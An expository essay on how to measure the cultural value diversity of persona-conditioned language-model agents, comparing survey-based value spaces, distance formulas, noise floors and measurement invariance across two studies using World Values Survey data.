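# Which value space to use when measuring the cultural diversity of AI agents

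## What it means to place agents and people in one value space

Researchers can write an identity into a language model's prompt, such as that of a respondent from Brazil, and have the model answer survey questions as that person might. A model given such an identity is called an agent, and the model it runs on is its backbone, which many agents can share. Giving an agent a country or culture to represent is usually called cultural conditioning. Groups of these agents now appear in simulated societies, in experiments on joint decision-making and on social platforms where no human takes part. Giving them different cultures is meant to make their values differ. Value diversity measures how far apart the agents' answers to questions about values are, on average.

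Suppose that someone tells five agents to be Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and a New Zealander. Do the five differ as much as the populations of those countries do? Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, put this question to 18 backbones, and all 18 fell short of the human level. Any answer of this sort comes out of six steps:

1. Choose the items, meaning survey questions with fixed answer options.
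2. Collect answers from the agents and from people. The human answers usually come from an existing survey.
3. Turn the answers into coordinates. The simplest coordinate is the number of the chosen option. The alternative is a dimension score, which combines several items that should all reflect one underlying value.
4. Choose a distance, the formula that turns two sets of coordinates into one number.
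5. Average the distance over all pairs. Five agents make ten pairs.
6. Repeat the calculation for the human populations and compare. The human result is the human reference.

A value space is the set of items or dimensions used as coordinates. A common measure of how far apart two respondents are is the normalised Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on every coordinate, divided by the largest value that root could have. The distance is 0 for identical respondents and 1 for respondents at opposite ends of every scale.

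Diversity differs from alignment, which is how closely an agent's answers match those of the population it represents. A group of agents can give widely spread answers that are far from the population's, or tightly bunched answers that are close to them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 language models and about 95,000 human survey respondents in one space and found most models farther from even the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Roughly 92 per cent of the squared gap came from the position of the models' centre, and the rest came from the shape and width of the distribution of answers around it.

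### Five candidate spaces

The World Values Survey is a long-running international poll on social, political, economic, religious and cultural values. Its raw answers make the largest space, with one coordinate per question (223 in the version Xu and colleagues used). Individuals give the answers, but a researcher can reduce them to one typical answer per question for each country.

The Inglehart–Welzel map compresses ten indicators from that survey into two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. It is meant to show how whole societies differ, and each point on the usual map is a country average, as Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) explain in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*.

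Geert Hofstede built his dimensions to describe differences between national cultures, starting from survey answers from employees of one multinational company. The current model has six country-level dimensions, including power distance and individualism.

Shalom Schwartz's basic values describe what a person treats as important in life. The classic list has ten values, and the refined list, which *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) applied to language models, has 19. Schwartz's framework works for individuals, and it is the one researchers use most to study the values of language models, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

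Moral Foundations Theory is narrower. It describes moral judgement as resting on six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Its current questionnaire has 36 items, six per foundation, and produces a profile of one individual.

### Countries and individuals

It matters whether a dimension describes countries or people, because a pattern can hold between countries but not among the people within them.

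Suppose a survey in three countries measures trust in strangers and willingness to sign petitions, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The national averages are (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.8), so the two items are perfectly correlated across countries. Four respondents from the country with the lowest averages answer (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3). The correlation among them is zero, so the more trusting respondents are no more willing to sign petitions than the less trusting ones. If responses in the other two countries vary around their averages in the same way, a dimension that averages the two items is excellent for ranking the countries, but it combines two unrelated traits when used to describe one person.

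*Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (2010) covered ten measures of whether people see themselves as independent or as embedded in their relations with others. The measures separated the groups as expected, but barely correlated with one another across individuals. Ten measures of cognitive style gave similar results. Hofstede, a psychologist by training, ran into this problem when he first tried to analyse more than 100,000 questionnaires from 40 countries person by person. He recalls in *The concept of culture* that the data made much more sense once he compared country means. Accordingly, the conditions of use on Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page rule out using his questionnaire to compare individuals.

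An agent does not fit neatly at either the individual or the country level. It is a single respondent, but Xu and colleagues prompted it to answer from the "typical cultural values" of its country, which is a request for something like a national average. Greco and colleagues instead had a model write tens of thousands of individual personas, each with its own biography and mix of attitudes. These personas spread over a much wider area of the Inglehart–Welzel map than countries do, as one would expect of individuals, so the wider spread is not evidence of superhuman cultural diversity.

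The possible error can be estimated from *A New Way to Look at the Data*, which puts the variability of values and personality traits within countries at 9 to 15 times the variability between them. If variability is read as variance and the variance between countries is set at 1, the squared distance between two country averages is 2 on average. For two people from different countries, it is between 2 × (1 + 9) = 20 and 2 × (1 + 15) = 32. After taking square roots, the people are 3.2 to 4 times as far apart as the averages. A group of agents that reaches 80 per cent of the human level against country averages would therefore reach only 20 to 25 per cent against individuals, with the same answers. The human reference therefore has to match the level at which the agents answer, and for agents with a "typical values" prompt the country level is the better choice.

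### Whether a questionnaire works the same way for both

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the formal version: among respondents with the same true level of a value, the distribution of answers must not depend on which group they belong to. They use a simple model of how an answer comes about:

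answer = baseline + loading × true value + noise

The loading measures how strongly answers to the item depend on the value. Full invariance requires every term to work the same way in people and agents. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should interpret a model's score as if it were a person's without testing for invariance.

Comparing diversity requires slightly less. Subtracting one agent's answer from another's removes the baseline, provided that the two agents share it. If all five agents answered half a point too high, the distances between them would stay the same. Similarly, Hofstede noticed that studies on new populations usually reproduce the differences between countries, though they cannot be expected to reproduce his country scores.

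Unequal loadings distort a comparison of spreads. Suppose that answers to an item depend half as strongly on the underlying value in agents as in people. Agents whose values differed as much as those of the human populations would then show half the human distance, and a researcher would wrongly report a loss of diversity. A comparison of spreads therefore needs metric invariance between agents and people, which means equal loadings but not necessarily equal baselines. It also needs one baseline shared by all the agents and another shared by all the human populations.

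There are good reasons to doubt even this. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality test. Such tests pair items like "I worry about things" with opposites such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and rejects the second, whereas a respondent who favours the top of the scale regardless of the item agrees with both. Average answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively across people on every trait (−0.69 to −0.82), but positively across models (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias towards one end of the scale accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people.

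Those were personality items, and the models had no cultural identities, so the percentages do not carry over directly to a Brazilian and a Chinese agent. But the result suggests a problem with comparing agents on different backbones. They probably do not share the same bias, so a difference in how they answer questions can look like a difference in values. Agents on the same backbone may share its bias, and subtracting their answers would then mostly cancel it.

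The evidence is weaker for value questionnaires. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers rewrote items to make it less obvious what each one measured. On a personality inventory, the share of variation in models' answers that followed the intended trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent. On a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, in five of eight models, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

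Researchers disagree about invariance even when comparing only people. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) lists Christian Welzel, co-creator of the Inglehart–Welzel map, among those who consider the strict requirement excessive, and reports the reply by Meuleman and co-authors that violations distort conclusions. Sokolov tested Welzel's index of emancipative values and found that only its pro-choice component was equivalent across countries, so the human reference has measurement problems even without agents.

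### The noise floor

Language models generate text partly at random, so two agents with the same backbone and the same identity will still answer some items differently. The noise floor is the diversity of a group whose members all have the same identity. When Xu and colleagues gave all five agents a Chinese identity, the average distance between them ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 on a scale of 0 to 100, depending on the backbone. National figures rest on large samples and contain far less random variation, so noise makes the agents look more diverse relative to people than they are.

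Subtracting the floor from the measured diversity would overcorrect. If the noise is independent of the identities, it adds to the squared distance rather than to the distance itself. A group that measures 30 with a floor of 12 would then have an identity-driven diversity of about √(30² − 12²), or 27.5, whereas subtraction would give 18. This is still an approximation, because some identities may make a model more erratic than others. Xu and colleagues treat their floor only as a point of reference.

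Repeated runs of one prompt also miss the instability that comes from the prompt's wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 small models five personas, then reworded the persona, the task instruction and the items, and changed the symbols labelling the answer options, all without changing the meaning. For a substantial share of personality items, these changes affected the answers more than the choice of persona did. A careful study would therefore measure both the diversity and its floor under several wordings.

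### The same answers in different spaces

Even with perfect invariance and no noise at all, the choice of coordinates can decide the result. Take four items on a scale from 0 to 1, say two about religion followed by two about trust, and two groups of three respondents:

- Group A answers (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5).
- Group B answers (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1).

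Group A disagrees about religion and agrees about trust; Group B does the reverse. On all four items the largest possible Euclidean distance is √4 = 2. In each group the two extreme respondents are √2 apart, which normalises to 0.71, and the middle one is 0.35 from either of them. The mean is 0.47 for both groups. Now replace the items with dimension scores:

| Coordinates | Diversity of A | Diversity of B | B divided by A |
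|---|---|---|---|
| All four items | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Average of the religion items | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the trust items | 0 | 0.67 | undefined |
| Average of all four items | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

If A were the human populations and B the agents, two researchers could both calculate correctly and get different results. The one using the four items would report that the agents are exactly as diverse as people, and the one using the religion dimension would report that the agents are all alike.

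The table also shows why a diversity figure means little unless its value space is given. Group A's answers are the same in every row, but its score is 0.47, 0.67, 0 or 0.33 depending on the space. Dropping axes can shorten an ordinary Euclidean distance but never lengthen it, because it removes squares from the sum. Greco and colleagues report that the two components of the Inglehart–Welzel map keep only 39 per cent of the variation in the ten indicators. The average squared distance between respondents is proportional to the variation, so before any rescaling a typical distance shrinks to about √0.39, or 62 per cent, of its length in the full ten-item space.

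Rescaling works in the other direction. Converting component scores to map coordinates multiplies the survival–self-expression axis by 1.81 and the traditional–secular axis by 1.61, so every distance grows even though no one has changed an opinion. Normalising is also a kind of rescaling, which is why Group A's figure in the table rises from 0.47 to 0.67. Its ordinary distance falls from 0.94 to 0.67, but the largest possible distance falls proportionally more, from 2 to 1.

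Comparing two published figures directly could be misleading. Xu and colleagues' study gives a human reference of 44.07 on a scale of 0 to 100, or about 0.44, which is the average distance between the typical answers of five countries on 223 questions. Zhang and colleagues give 0.484 for human populations, which is the greatest distance between any two countries' whole distributions of answers in ten Schwartz dimensions. Because the two figures measure different things, their closeness is a coincidence. There is also no table for converting between value spaces. Didenko and colleagues point out that a position on Schwartz's self-direction value has no counterpart on the axis from sacred to secular values.

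The diversity ratio is the diversity of the agents divided by that of the human reference, with the same items, coordinates and formula used for both. Xu and colleagues' most diverse single-backbone group scored 36.12 against the human 44.07, a ratio of 0.82. Multiplying every coordinate by ten leaves the ratio unchanged because the factor cancels, but multiplying the dimensions by different factors can change it. With multipliers of 1.81 for self-expression and 1.61 for secular values, a gap in self-expression counts for about 12 per cent more than an equal gap in secular values. This raises the ratio for agents that differ mainly in self-expression and lowers it for agents that differ mainly in religion. Leaving a dimension out is the extreme case, equivalent to a multiplier of zero. In the last column of the table, the ratio for the same six respondents is 1 with all four items, 0 with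 religion alone, and undefined with trust alone.

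## Raw survey answers: two diversity scores from the World Values Survey

When researchers use raw answers as coordinates, they don't need a theory of which questions belong together, but they still have to choose the questions, the human answers and the distance formula. One research group made these choices so differently in two studies that the resulting scores are not comparable.

### One typical answer per country

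Xu and colleagues used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which surveyed people in 57 countries between 2017 and 2020. They kept 223 of its 260 questions, dropping 37 about the details of daily life. They chose 19 of the countries, but most of their results come from the five in the earlier example, which differ a good deal in reality. The 18 backbone models belong to the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Llama families, and the newest date from April 2026.

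The prompt asks only for a country's typical values. It gives no age, occupation or life story, because the researchers wanted to measure what the backbone already associates with a culture. In the human data, a country's coordinate on each question is its most common answer, which leaves out all disagreement within the country. The researchers took this practice from earlier work, including *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024).

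Written out for survey answers, the normalised Euclidean distance between two agents is

distance = √(sum of (x − y)²) / √(sum of Δ²)

Here x and y are the option numbers that the two agents chose on a question, and Δ is the largest possible difference, which is the number of options minus one. Both sums run over the questions that both agents answered. Suppose there are three questions, with two, four and ten options, and one agent answers (1, 2, 3) and the other (2, 4, 6). The differences are 1, 2 and 3, so the numerator is √14. The denominator is √(1 + 9 + 81) = √91, and the distance is 0.39, or 39 on the study's scale of 0 to 100.

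If an agent refuses a question, that question drops out for every pair that includes the agent. Refusals are not random. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) found that a small Llama model refused questions about homosexuality and abortion under every prompt tested. Countries disagree strongly about both subjects, so losing those questions would probably lower the measured diversity.

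Xu and colleagues average the distances in two ways. Pairwise diversity is the mean over all ten pairs of agents. Structural diversity is the mean over only the four distances in the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all five agents. They use fewer distances because many pairs are redundant. If two agents are nearly identical, their distances to a third agent are nearly equal, so the pairwise mean counts almost the same distance twice.

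The two averages can rank the diversity of groups differently. In a group of five agents on a single axis from 0 to 1, three could be at 0 and two at 1. Six of the ten pairs are then a full unit apart, so the pairwise average is 0.6. If the agents are instead at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the pairwise average falls to 0.5, even though the group has five opinions rather than two. The tree average is 0.25 in both cases.

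*Measuring Diversity* (2024) treats this as a formal defect of the pairwise average, which can reach its maximum on a collection full of duplicates. But the tree average breaks another of that paper's requirements, that diversity should rise whenever any distance rises. Six of the ten distances lie outside the tree, and lengthening one of them changes nothing. Neither average is clearly better, so it makes sense to report both:

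| Group of five | Over pairs | Ratio to human | Over the tree | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human populations | 44.07 | 1 | 39.37 | 1 |
| Most diverse backbone (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 36.12 | 0.82 | 29.60 | 0.75 |
| Least diverse backbone (Qwen2.5-32B) | 20.44 | 0.46 | 16.19 | 0.41 |

The ratios are lower over the tree because the agents cluster more unevenly than the countries do. The tree average is 89 per cent of the pairwise average for the human populations, so none of the five countries has a very close neighbour. For the agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is 82 per cent.

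Newer backbones are not reliably more diverse. Pairwise diversity fell from 34.98 for Llama 3.1 70B to 23.60 for Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5 mini (25.06 versus 31.43). But diversity rose across the three Qwen models, from 20.44 to 24.61 to 29.82.

Putting the five agents on different backbones raises the diversity score slightly. Xu and colleagues scored all 1.89 million ways of assigning 18 backbones to five cultures. The most diverse combination scored about 37.8, or 0.86 of the human reference, which is 1.65 points more than the best single backbone. This gain is probably an overestimate. The top combination scored high partly because of random variation in its answers, and different backbones may also have different biases in how they use a scale.

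Choosing other countries did not close the gap either. The researchers tried every group of five from the 19 cultures on three backbones, and the most diverse groups scored between 29.2 and 35.5. They also varied the number of agents from 2 to 19 and compared the most diverse set of agents with the most diverse set of countries at each size. The agents' shortfall grew as the sets got larger.

### How much of the score is noise

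Xu and colleagues ran their noise test on nine of the 18 backbones, using five Chinese agents on each. The noise floors ranged from 4.57 to 15.21 for the pairwise score and from 3.83 to 14.28 for the tree score. The main text gives the range as 6.98 to 15.21, but in the appendix table 6.98 is a tree score and 15.21 is a pairwise score.

Subtracting this noise from the squared distance widens the gap between agents and people. The best score of 36.12 becomes √(36.12² − 4.57²) = 35.8 with the lowest floor in the table and √(36.12² − 15.21²) = 32.8 with the highest. The ratio falls from 0.82 to between 0.74 and 0.81, and the gap goes from 8 points to between 8 and 11, so the study's main conclusion still holds.

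The ranking of the backbones is less certain. Suppose two backbones both score 25, but one has a floor of 5 and the other a floor of 15. After the correction they score 24.5 and 20, so they tied only because the second is more erratic. The correction also matters more for low scores. With a floor of 15.21, the lowest score would shrink from 20.44 to 13.7, and its ratio from 0.46 to 0.31. Comparing backbones therefore requires a separate floor for each one, ideally for several identities.

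This floor leaves out the effect of a prompt's wording, which can also be large. Nguyen and Ahmad put ten survey questions to 12 models, using ten random seeds and 30 versions of the system prompt. They measured the noise for each model and question by adding the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across wordings. The noise was larger than the spread between the models' average answers in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent.

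That percentage is somewhat high, because adding two standard deviations overstates the combined noise when the errors are independent. For example, if each is 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, their sum of 1.2 exceeds the spread, but the usual formula for independent errors gives √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85, which does not. The study also measured the spread between models without a national identity, which may be narrower than the spread between a Brazilian and a Chinese agent.

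### Individual respondents on 31 questions

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), who had all worked on *Beyond Alignment*, used the same survey wave in *Aligned but Flattened*. They took 31 questions and 14 countries, with 80 real respondents from each country. Each agent's prompt describes a persona by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, a method taken from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024). The prompt also tells the agent to convince readers that the persona chose the answer, which may encourage it to exaggerate. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the models always gave their most probable answer, without sampling noise.

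On a question with ordered options, the distance between two respondents is the absolute difference between their answers divided by the largest possible difference. On a question with unordered options, the distance is 0 if they chose the same answer and 1 if they did not. The diversity score is the average distance over questions and over pairs of respondents from different countries, multiplied by 100.

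People score 37.9 on this measure. The study's six open models, which have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, scored between 17.5 and 31.2. The researchers then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on survey answers from 20 respondents per country. Alignment rose in every model family, by up to 11.9 points, but diversity fell to between 0.5 and 10.6.

Zhang, Xu and Zhang interpret scores this low as a more than 90 per cent probability that personas from different cultures give identical answers. This does not follow from their formula, which weights differences between answers by their size. Neighbouring answers on a four-option question are a third of the range apart, so the score could be 10 even if 30 per cent of pairs gave different answers.

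The researchers also found the collapse without a distance formula, by counting how many different options appeared in the answers to each question. The average was 3.61 for people, 2.06 to 2.66 for the original models, and 1.06 to 1.71 after fine-tuning, so some of the fine-tuned models gave nearly every persona the same answer.

The two designs differ in almost every respect:

| | *Beyond Alignment* | *Aligned but Flattened* |
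|---|---|---|
| Questions | 223 | 31, each in three wordings |
| Countries behind the human reference | 5 | 14 |
| Human answers | Most common answer in each country | 80 individuals per country |
| Instruction to the agent | Give typical answers for a country | Answer as a person with a given background |
| Distance | Euclidean, over all questions together | Absolute for ordered answers, all-or-nothing for the rest |
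| Random sampling | Yes | No |
| Human reference | 44.07 | 37.9 |
| Agents without fine-tuning | 20.4 to 36.1 | 17.5 to 31.2 |

The score of 44.07 measures how far apart the typical answers of five countries are, while 37.9 measures how far apart the answers of two individuals from different countries are, so they are not competing estimates of human diversity. The diversity ratios are even more alike, running from 0.46 to 0.82 in both studies, but this is also a coincidence because the models, questions and formulas are all different.

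Individuals score lower than countries, although people normally differ much more than national averages do. The country score uses each country's most common answer, not its average, and that answer can jump by one or more options when opinion shifts slightly. The Euclidean formula also gives extra weight to large disagreements, and the two scores use different questions.

A bigger worry is that little of the 37.9 may be cultural. Zhang, Xu and Zhang give no score for pairs of people from the same country. If the variance within countries is 9 to 15 times the variance between them, as estimated earlier, two compatriots are on average 95 to 97 per cent as far apart as two people from different countries. On that assumption, pairs of compatriots would score about 36 or 37. The agents have the same problem, because a Nigerian teacher and a Russian pensioner may answer differently because of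 age or class. Adding same-country pairs, for both people and agents, would separate cultural differences from these other differences.

### Why the studies disagree about alignment

The studies also reach different conclusions about whether alignment reduces diversity. Across the 18 backbones in *Beyond Alignment*, the correlation between alignment and diversity was −0.12 (confidence interval −0.56 to 0.37), which shows no clear relationship. Across the six original models in *Aligned but Flattened*, the correlation was −0.91.

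Part of the stronger correlation may arise because the second study scores alignment by comparing each agent with an individual. Suppose 60 per cent of people in every country answer yes to a yes/no question, and nothing in the personas shows which people those are. A model that always answers yes will match 60 per cent of respondents and have a diversity of zero. A model that answers yes for a random 60 per cent of personas will match only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent, but its diversity will be 48 per cent, the same as the human level. When personas lack this information, a model therefore scores higher on alignment by giving everyone the majority answer.

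The fine-tuned models lean towards the most common human answer. People choose it 50 per cent of the time, while the original models chose it 39 to 42 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned models 46 to 58 per cent. But this tendency doesn't explain every case. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of the human respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "not very much". "Somewhat" would have been closer on average, since more than half of the respondents chose it, although the researchers see "not very much" as a safe middle option that is close to most human answers.

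In *Beyond Alignment*, each agent has a single target, its country's typical answer, so the incentive to give everyone the same answer is much weaker. Agents that all matched their targets would also reproduce the human diversity score of 44.07.

### What the distance formula counts

Rewriting the Euclidean formula brings out two choices that are easy to miss. Let d be the disagreement on a question as a share of its range, so that d = |x − y| / Δ. Then

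distance = √(sum of Δ²d² / sum of Δ²)

Each question has a weight of Δ², and the formula squares the disagreement before averaging.

The weights depend only on the number of answer options. A yes/no question has a Δ of 1 and a weight of 1, a four-option question has a weight of 9, and a ten-point question has a weight of 81. Nine reversed yes/no answers count as much as a three-step difference on a single ten-point question, because 9 × 1² = 3².

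The questionnaire for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey contains many scales of both kinds. Of its 260 core questions, 51 use a ten-point scale. They make up 20 per cent of the questions but 72 per cent of the largest possible squared distance. The 36 questions with two options make up 14 per cent of the questions and 0.6 per cent of the squared distance. This changes the importance of whole topics:

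| Topic in the questionnaire | Number of questions | Share of questions | Share of largest squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical values and norms | 23 | 9% | 29% |
| Political culture and regimes | 25 | 10% | 20% |
| Science and technology | 6 | 2% | 9% |
| Social capital, trust and membership | 49 | 19% | 8% |
| Social values, attitudes and stereotypes | 45 | 17% | 5% |
| Religious values | 12 | 5% | 3% |
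| Migration | 10 | 4% | 1% |

The six questions about science have two and a half times the combined weight of the 12 about religion, only because the survey asks about science on ten-point scales. Among the religion questions, the one on the importance of God has a weight of 81, while those on belief in God, life after death, hell and heaven have a combined weight of 4. Another 19 questions, on whether acts such as divorce, tax fraud or terrorism can be justified, account for 27 per cent of the total weight.

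These are shares of the largest possible distance. If nearly everyone says terrorism is never justifiable, that question adds almost nothing to the actual distance, whatever its weight. The figures also cover the whole core questionnaire, and Xu and colleagues do not list the 37 questions they dropped. Questions about daily life mostly have short scales, so the long scales probably have slightly more weight in the remaining 223 questions.

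The weights affect the diversity ratio whenever agents reproduce a different share of people's disagreement on short scales than on long ones. Suppose people disagree by the same share of the range on every question, and agents reproduce 90 per cent of that disagreement on the short scales but only half of it on the ten-point scales. With the Euclidean weights above, the ratio is √(0.28 × 0.9² + 0.72 × 0.5²), or 0.64. With equal weights, it is √(0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5²), or 0.84. An easy fix is to divide every answer by Δ before calculating the distance. Zhang, Xu and Zhang do this for ordered questions, so all their questions count equally.

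Squaring is the other choice. Compare two patterns of disagreement on questions with scales of equal length:

- Two countries disagree completely on 20 per cent of the questions and agree on the rest.
- Two agents disagree by half the range on 40 per cent of the questions and agree on the rest.

The mean absolute distance is 0.20 in both cases. The Euclidean distance is √0.20, or 0.45, for the countries and √(0.4 × 0.5²), or 0.32, for the agents. The ratio of agent diversity to country diversity is therefore 1 with absolute distance and 0.71 with Euclidean distance. Agents that avoid the ends of the scale will look less diverse relative to countries under the Euclidean formula. The right formula depends on whether a disagreement across the full scale on one question should count for more than disagreements across half the scale on two. There is a good case that it should for questions such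 as whether abortion can ever be justified, but neither study includes an argument for its choice.

Either formula can give misleading distances when a question's options are wrongly treated as ordered or unordered. Xu and colleagues treat all their options as ordered by degree of support for a view. But six questions in the survey ask respondents to pick a priority from a list, such as economic growth, strong defence, more say for the people, and more beautiful cities. If any of these are among the 223, an agent that prefers growth is three times as far from one that prefers beautiful cities as from one that prefers defence, because of the order of the list. The all-or-nothing rule in *Aligned but Flattened* avoids this problem. But the paper discusses attendance at religious services separately from its ordered questions, even though the seven options run from more than once a week to never.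 If the rule applies there, someone who attends weekly is as far from someone who attends more often as from someone who never goes.

*The Culture Within* (2026) uses a third formula, cosine distance, to compare the survey profiles of 43 countries. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two profiles. It depends on the proportions between the answers and not on their overall size, so the profiles (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a distance of 0, although they were 0.39 apart in the example above. The paper notes that its distance is only one of several ways to summarise cultural values.

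### The case for and against raw answers

Raw answers let a researcher measure diversity without first adopting a theory of values. Averaging questions into a dimension can hide real disagreements. An agent that accepts divorce and condemns tax fraud has the same average permissiveness as one that accepts tax fraud and condemns divorce, but their raw answers are far apart. Raw answers also let a researcher trace a score back to particular questions. Xu and colleagues traced scores this way for two backbones. Grok 3 agents tended to stay close to their country's typical answer and to one another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tended to be more diverse but further from the human answers.

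The main objection is that the distance depends on the survey's mix of topics, which its designers did not choose to make distances meaningful. Dividing by Δ does not fix this. Even with equal weights, a tenth of the space is confidence in organisations, because 26 questions are about the press, the police, the World Bank and so on. If people who distrust one of these organisations usually distrust most of the others, the distance counts a single difference in general trust 26 times. Agents that reproduced this trait perfectly and nothing else would get credit for a tenth of the survey.

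By a count of the questionnaire, 56 of the 260 questions are about what respondents have done, experienced or know rather than what they value. They cover, for example, whether respondents have gone without food, belong to a sports club, or know where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. Xu and colleagues dropped only 37 questions, so at least 19 of these remain. A Nigerian agent and a New Zealand agent can answer them differently because the backbone has some information about living conditions in the two countries.

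Raw answers are also noisier than dimension scores. Averaging several answers partly cancels their independent random errors, while in the raw space every error adds its full square to the distance. Averaging ten questions that measure the same thing divides the noise by √10, which would lower a floor of 15 to about 5 without shrinking any real difference that the ten questions share.

A shorter list of questions reduces the repetition but makes the result depend on which questions are selected. Of the 31 questions in *Aligned but Flattened*, six are about confidence in organisations and none are about homosexuality, abortion or divorce, which carry great weight in *Beyond Alignment*. The earlier *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* used 30 questions chosen to allow for cultural variation. That choice suits a test of alignment, but in a test of diversity it would raise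 the human diversity score used as the reference.

A short list also may not represent the rest. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) tested the assumption that a model that matches a culture on a narrow set of issues also matches it on others. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, the assumption failed. The test concerned alignment, but diversity measured on a few issues could mislead in the same way.

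Raw answers are a reasonable choice for a first look, because they will show a failure to reproduce human diversity wherever it occurs. A better version would divide each answer by its range, count any two different answers to an unordered question as fully different, and give each topic the same total weight. The shortfall is fairly robust, since it appears for typical answers and for individuals, with and without random sampling, and under both distances. The size of the shortfall is not robust, so other studies should not use the ratio of 0.82 as a benchmark.

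### Whether the score predicts group decisions

A diversity score would be more useful if it predicted how a group of agents behaves. Xu and colleagues tested whether it does with participatory budgeting, a procedure in which citizens vote on how to spend public money. They wrote 13 projects, one for each topic in the survey, including a religious heritage festival, a network of safety cameras and a green energy programme. Five agents each voted for four projects, and the researchers repeated the vote 20 times, for a total of 100 ballots and 400 approvals. Four projects would get 100 approvals each if all the ballots were identical, and all 13 would get about 31 each if the votes were spread evenly.

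The researchers ran the vote twice with agents on Claude Opus 4.7, once with the least diverse group of five cultures and once with the most diverse. The least diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the most diverse group spread its votes over many more. The pattern was similar with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

But the two groups consisted of different cultures, so something about those countries could explain the result, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The test also resembled the survey, since its projects came from the survey's topics and the prompt again asked for typical priorities. A model that gives different survey answers for five countries will probably give different votes for them too. This shows that the backbone is consistent, but not that diversity in this value space broadens decisions. A cleaner test would keep the same five cultures and change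 the backbone, for example by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro at 36.12 with Qwen2.5-32B at 20.44.

In another experiment, each agent saw the other four agents' answers before answering each question again. Diversity fell on every backbone, by 1.27 points on average after one round, and never returned to its starting level over five rounds. The change is small compared with the noise floor, but it was always in the same direction. However, the prompt told the agents that they could consider the other answers before deciding, so some of the convergence may be compliance.

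## The Inglehart–Welzel map: two dimensions from ten questions

The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten indicators from the World Values Survey instead of 223 raw answers. Its creators, the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, reduced the ten indicators to two coordinates, so a country or an agent appears as a point on a chart.

### From ten questions to a point

Each axis draws mainly on five of the ten indicators:

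- Traditional to secular-rational values: how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion is justifiable, how proud the respondent is of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and an autonomy index. The index comes from a question about what children should learn at home. Independence and determination count towards autonomy, while obedience and religious faith count against it.
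- Survival to self-expression values: how happy the respondent is, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether the respondent has signed a petition, whether they trust most people, and a post-materialist index. For this index, respondents choose two national goals out of four. The score rises if they prefer free speech and more say in government to order and stable prices.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, brought the map to language models. They rebuilt it from 393,536 interviews in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in five steps:

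1. Standardise every answer by subtracting the average over all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation.
2. Run a principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between respondents, and then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that varies most in what remains.
3. Rotate the two axes until each question counts mainly towards one of them. Turning the axes does not change the distances between points.
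4. Rescale the scores to the published coordinates. Self-expression is 1.81 times the first component plus 0.38, and secular-rational values are 1.61 times the second component minus 0.01.
5. Average the respondents in each survey of a country, and then average that country's surveys.

Because of the last step, a country with surveys in 2006 and 2018 appears about where it stood between those years. Five of the 112 countries dropped out because their surveys lacked at least one of the ten questions, leaving 107.

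The two components kept 39 per cent of the variation between individuals, the same share that Greco and colleagues reported. The components capture what the questions have in common, and answers to different questions are often more strongly correlated across countries than across individuals. The map therefore probably keeps more than 39 per cent of the variation between national averages.

Other researchers have built the map differently, and their units do not match. Zhang (2025), in *EthosGPT*, had GPT-4 answer as an average person from each of 126 cultures. She standardised each answer by dividing it by range/√12, the standard deviation of answers spread evenly over the scale. This gives 0.29 for a two-option question such as trust, while the real standard deviation in the World Values Survey is about 0.45. For the four-option happiness question, it gives 0.87, while the real figure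 is 0.73. Relative to a difference in happiness, a difference in trust therefore counts about 84 per cent more than it does under the usual method.

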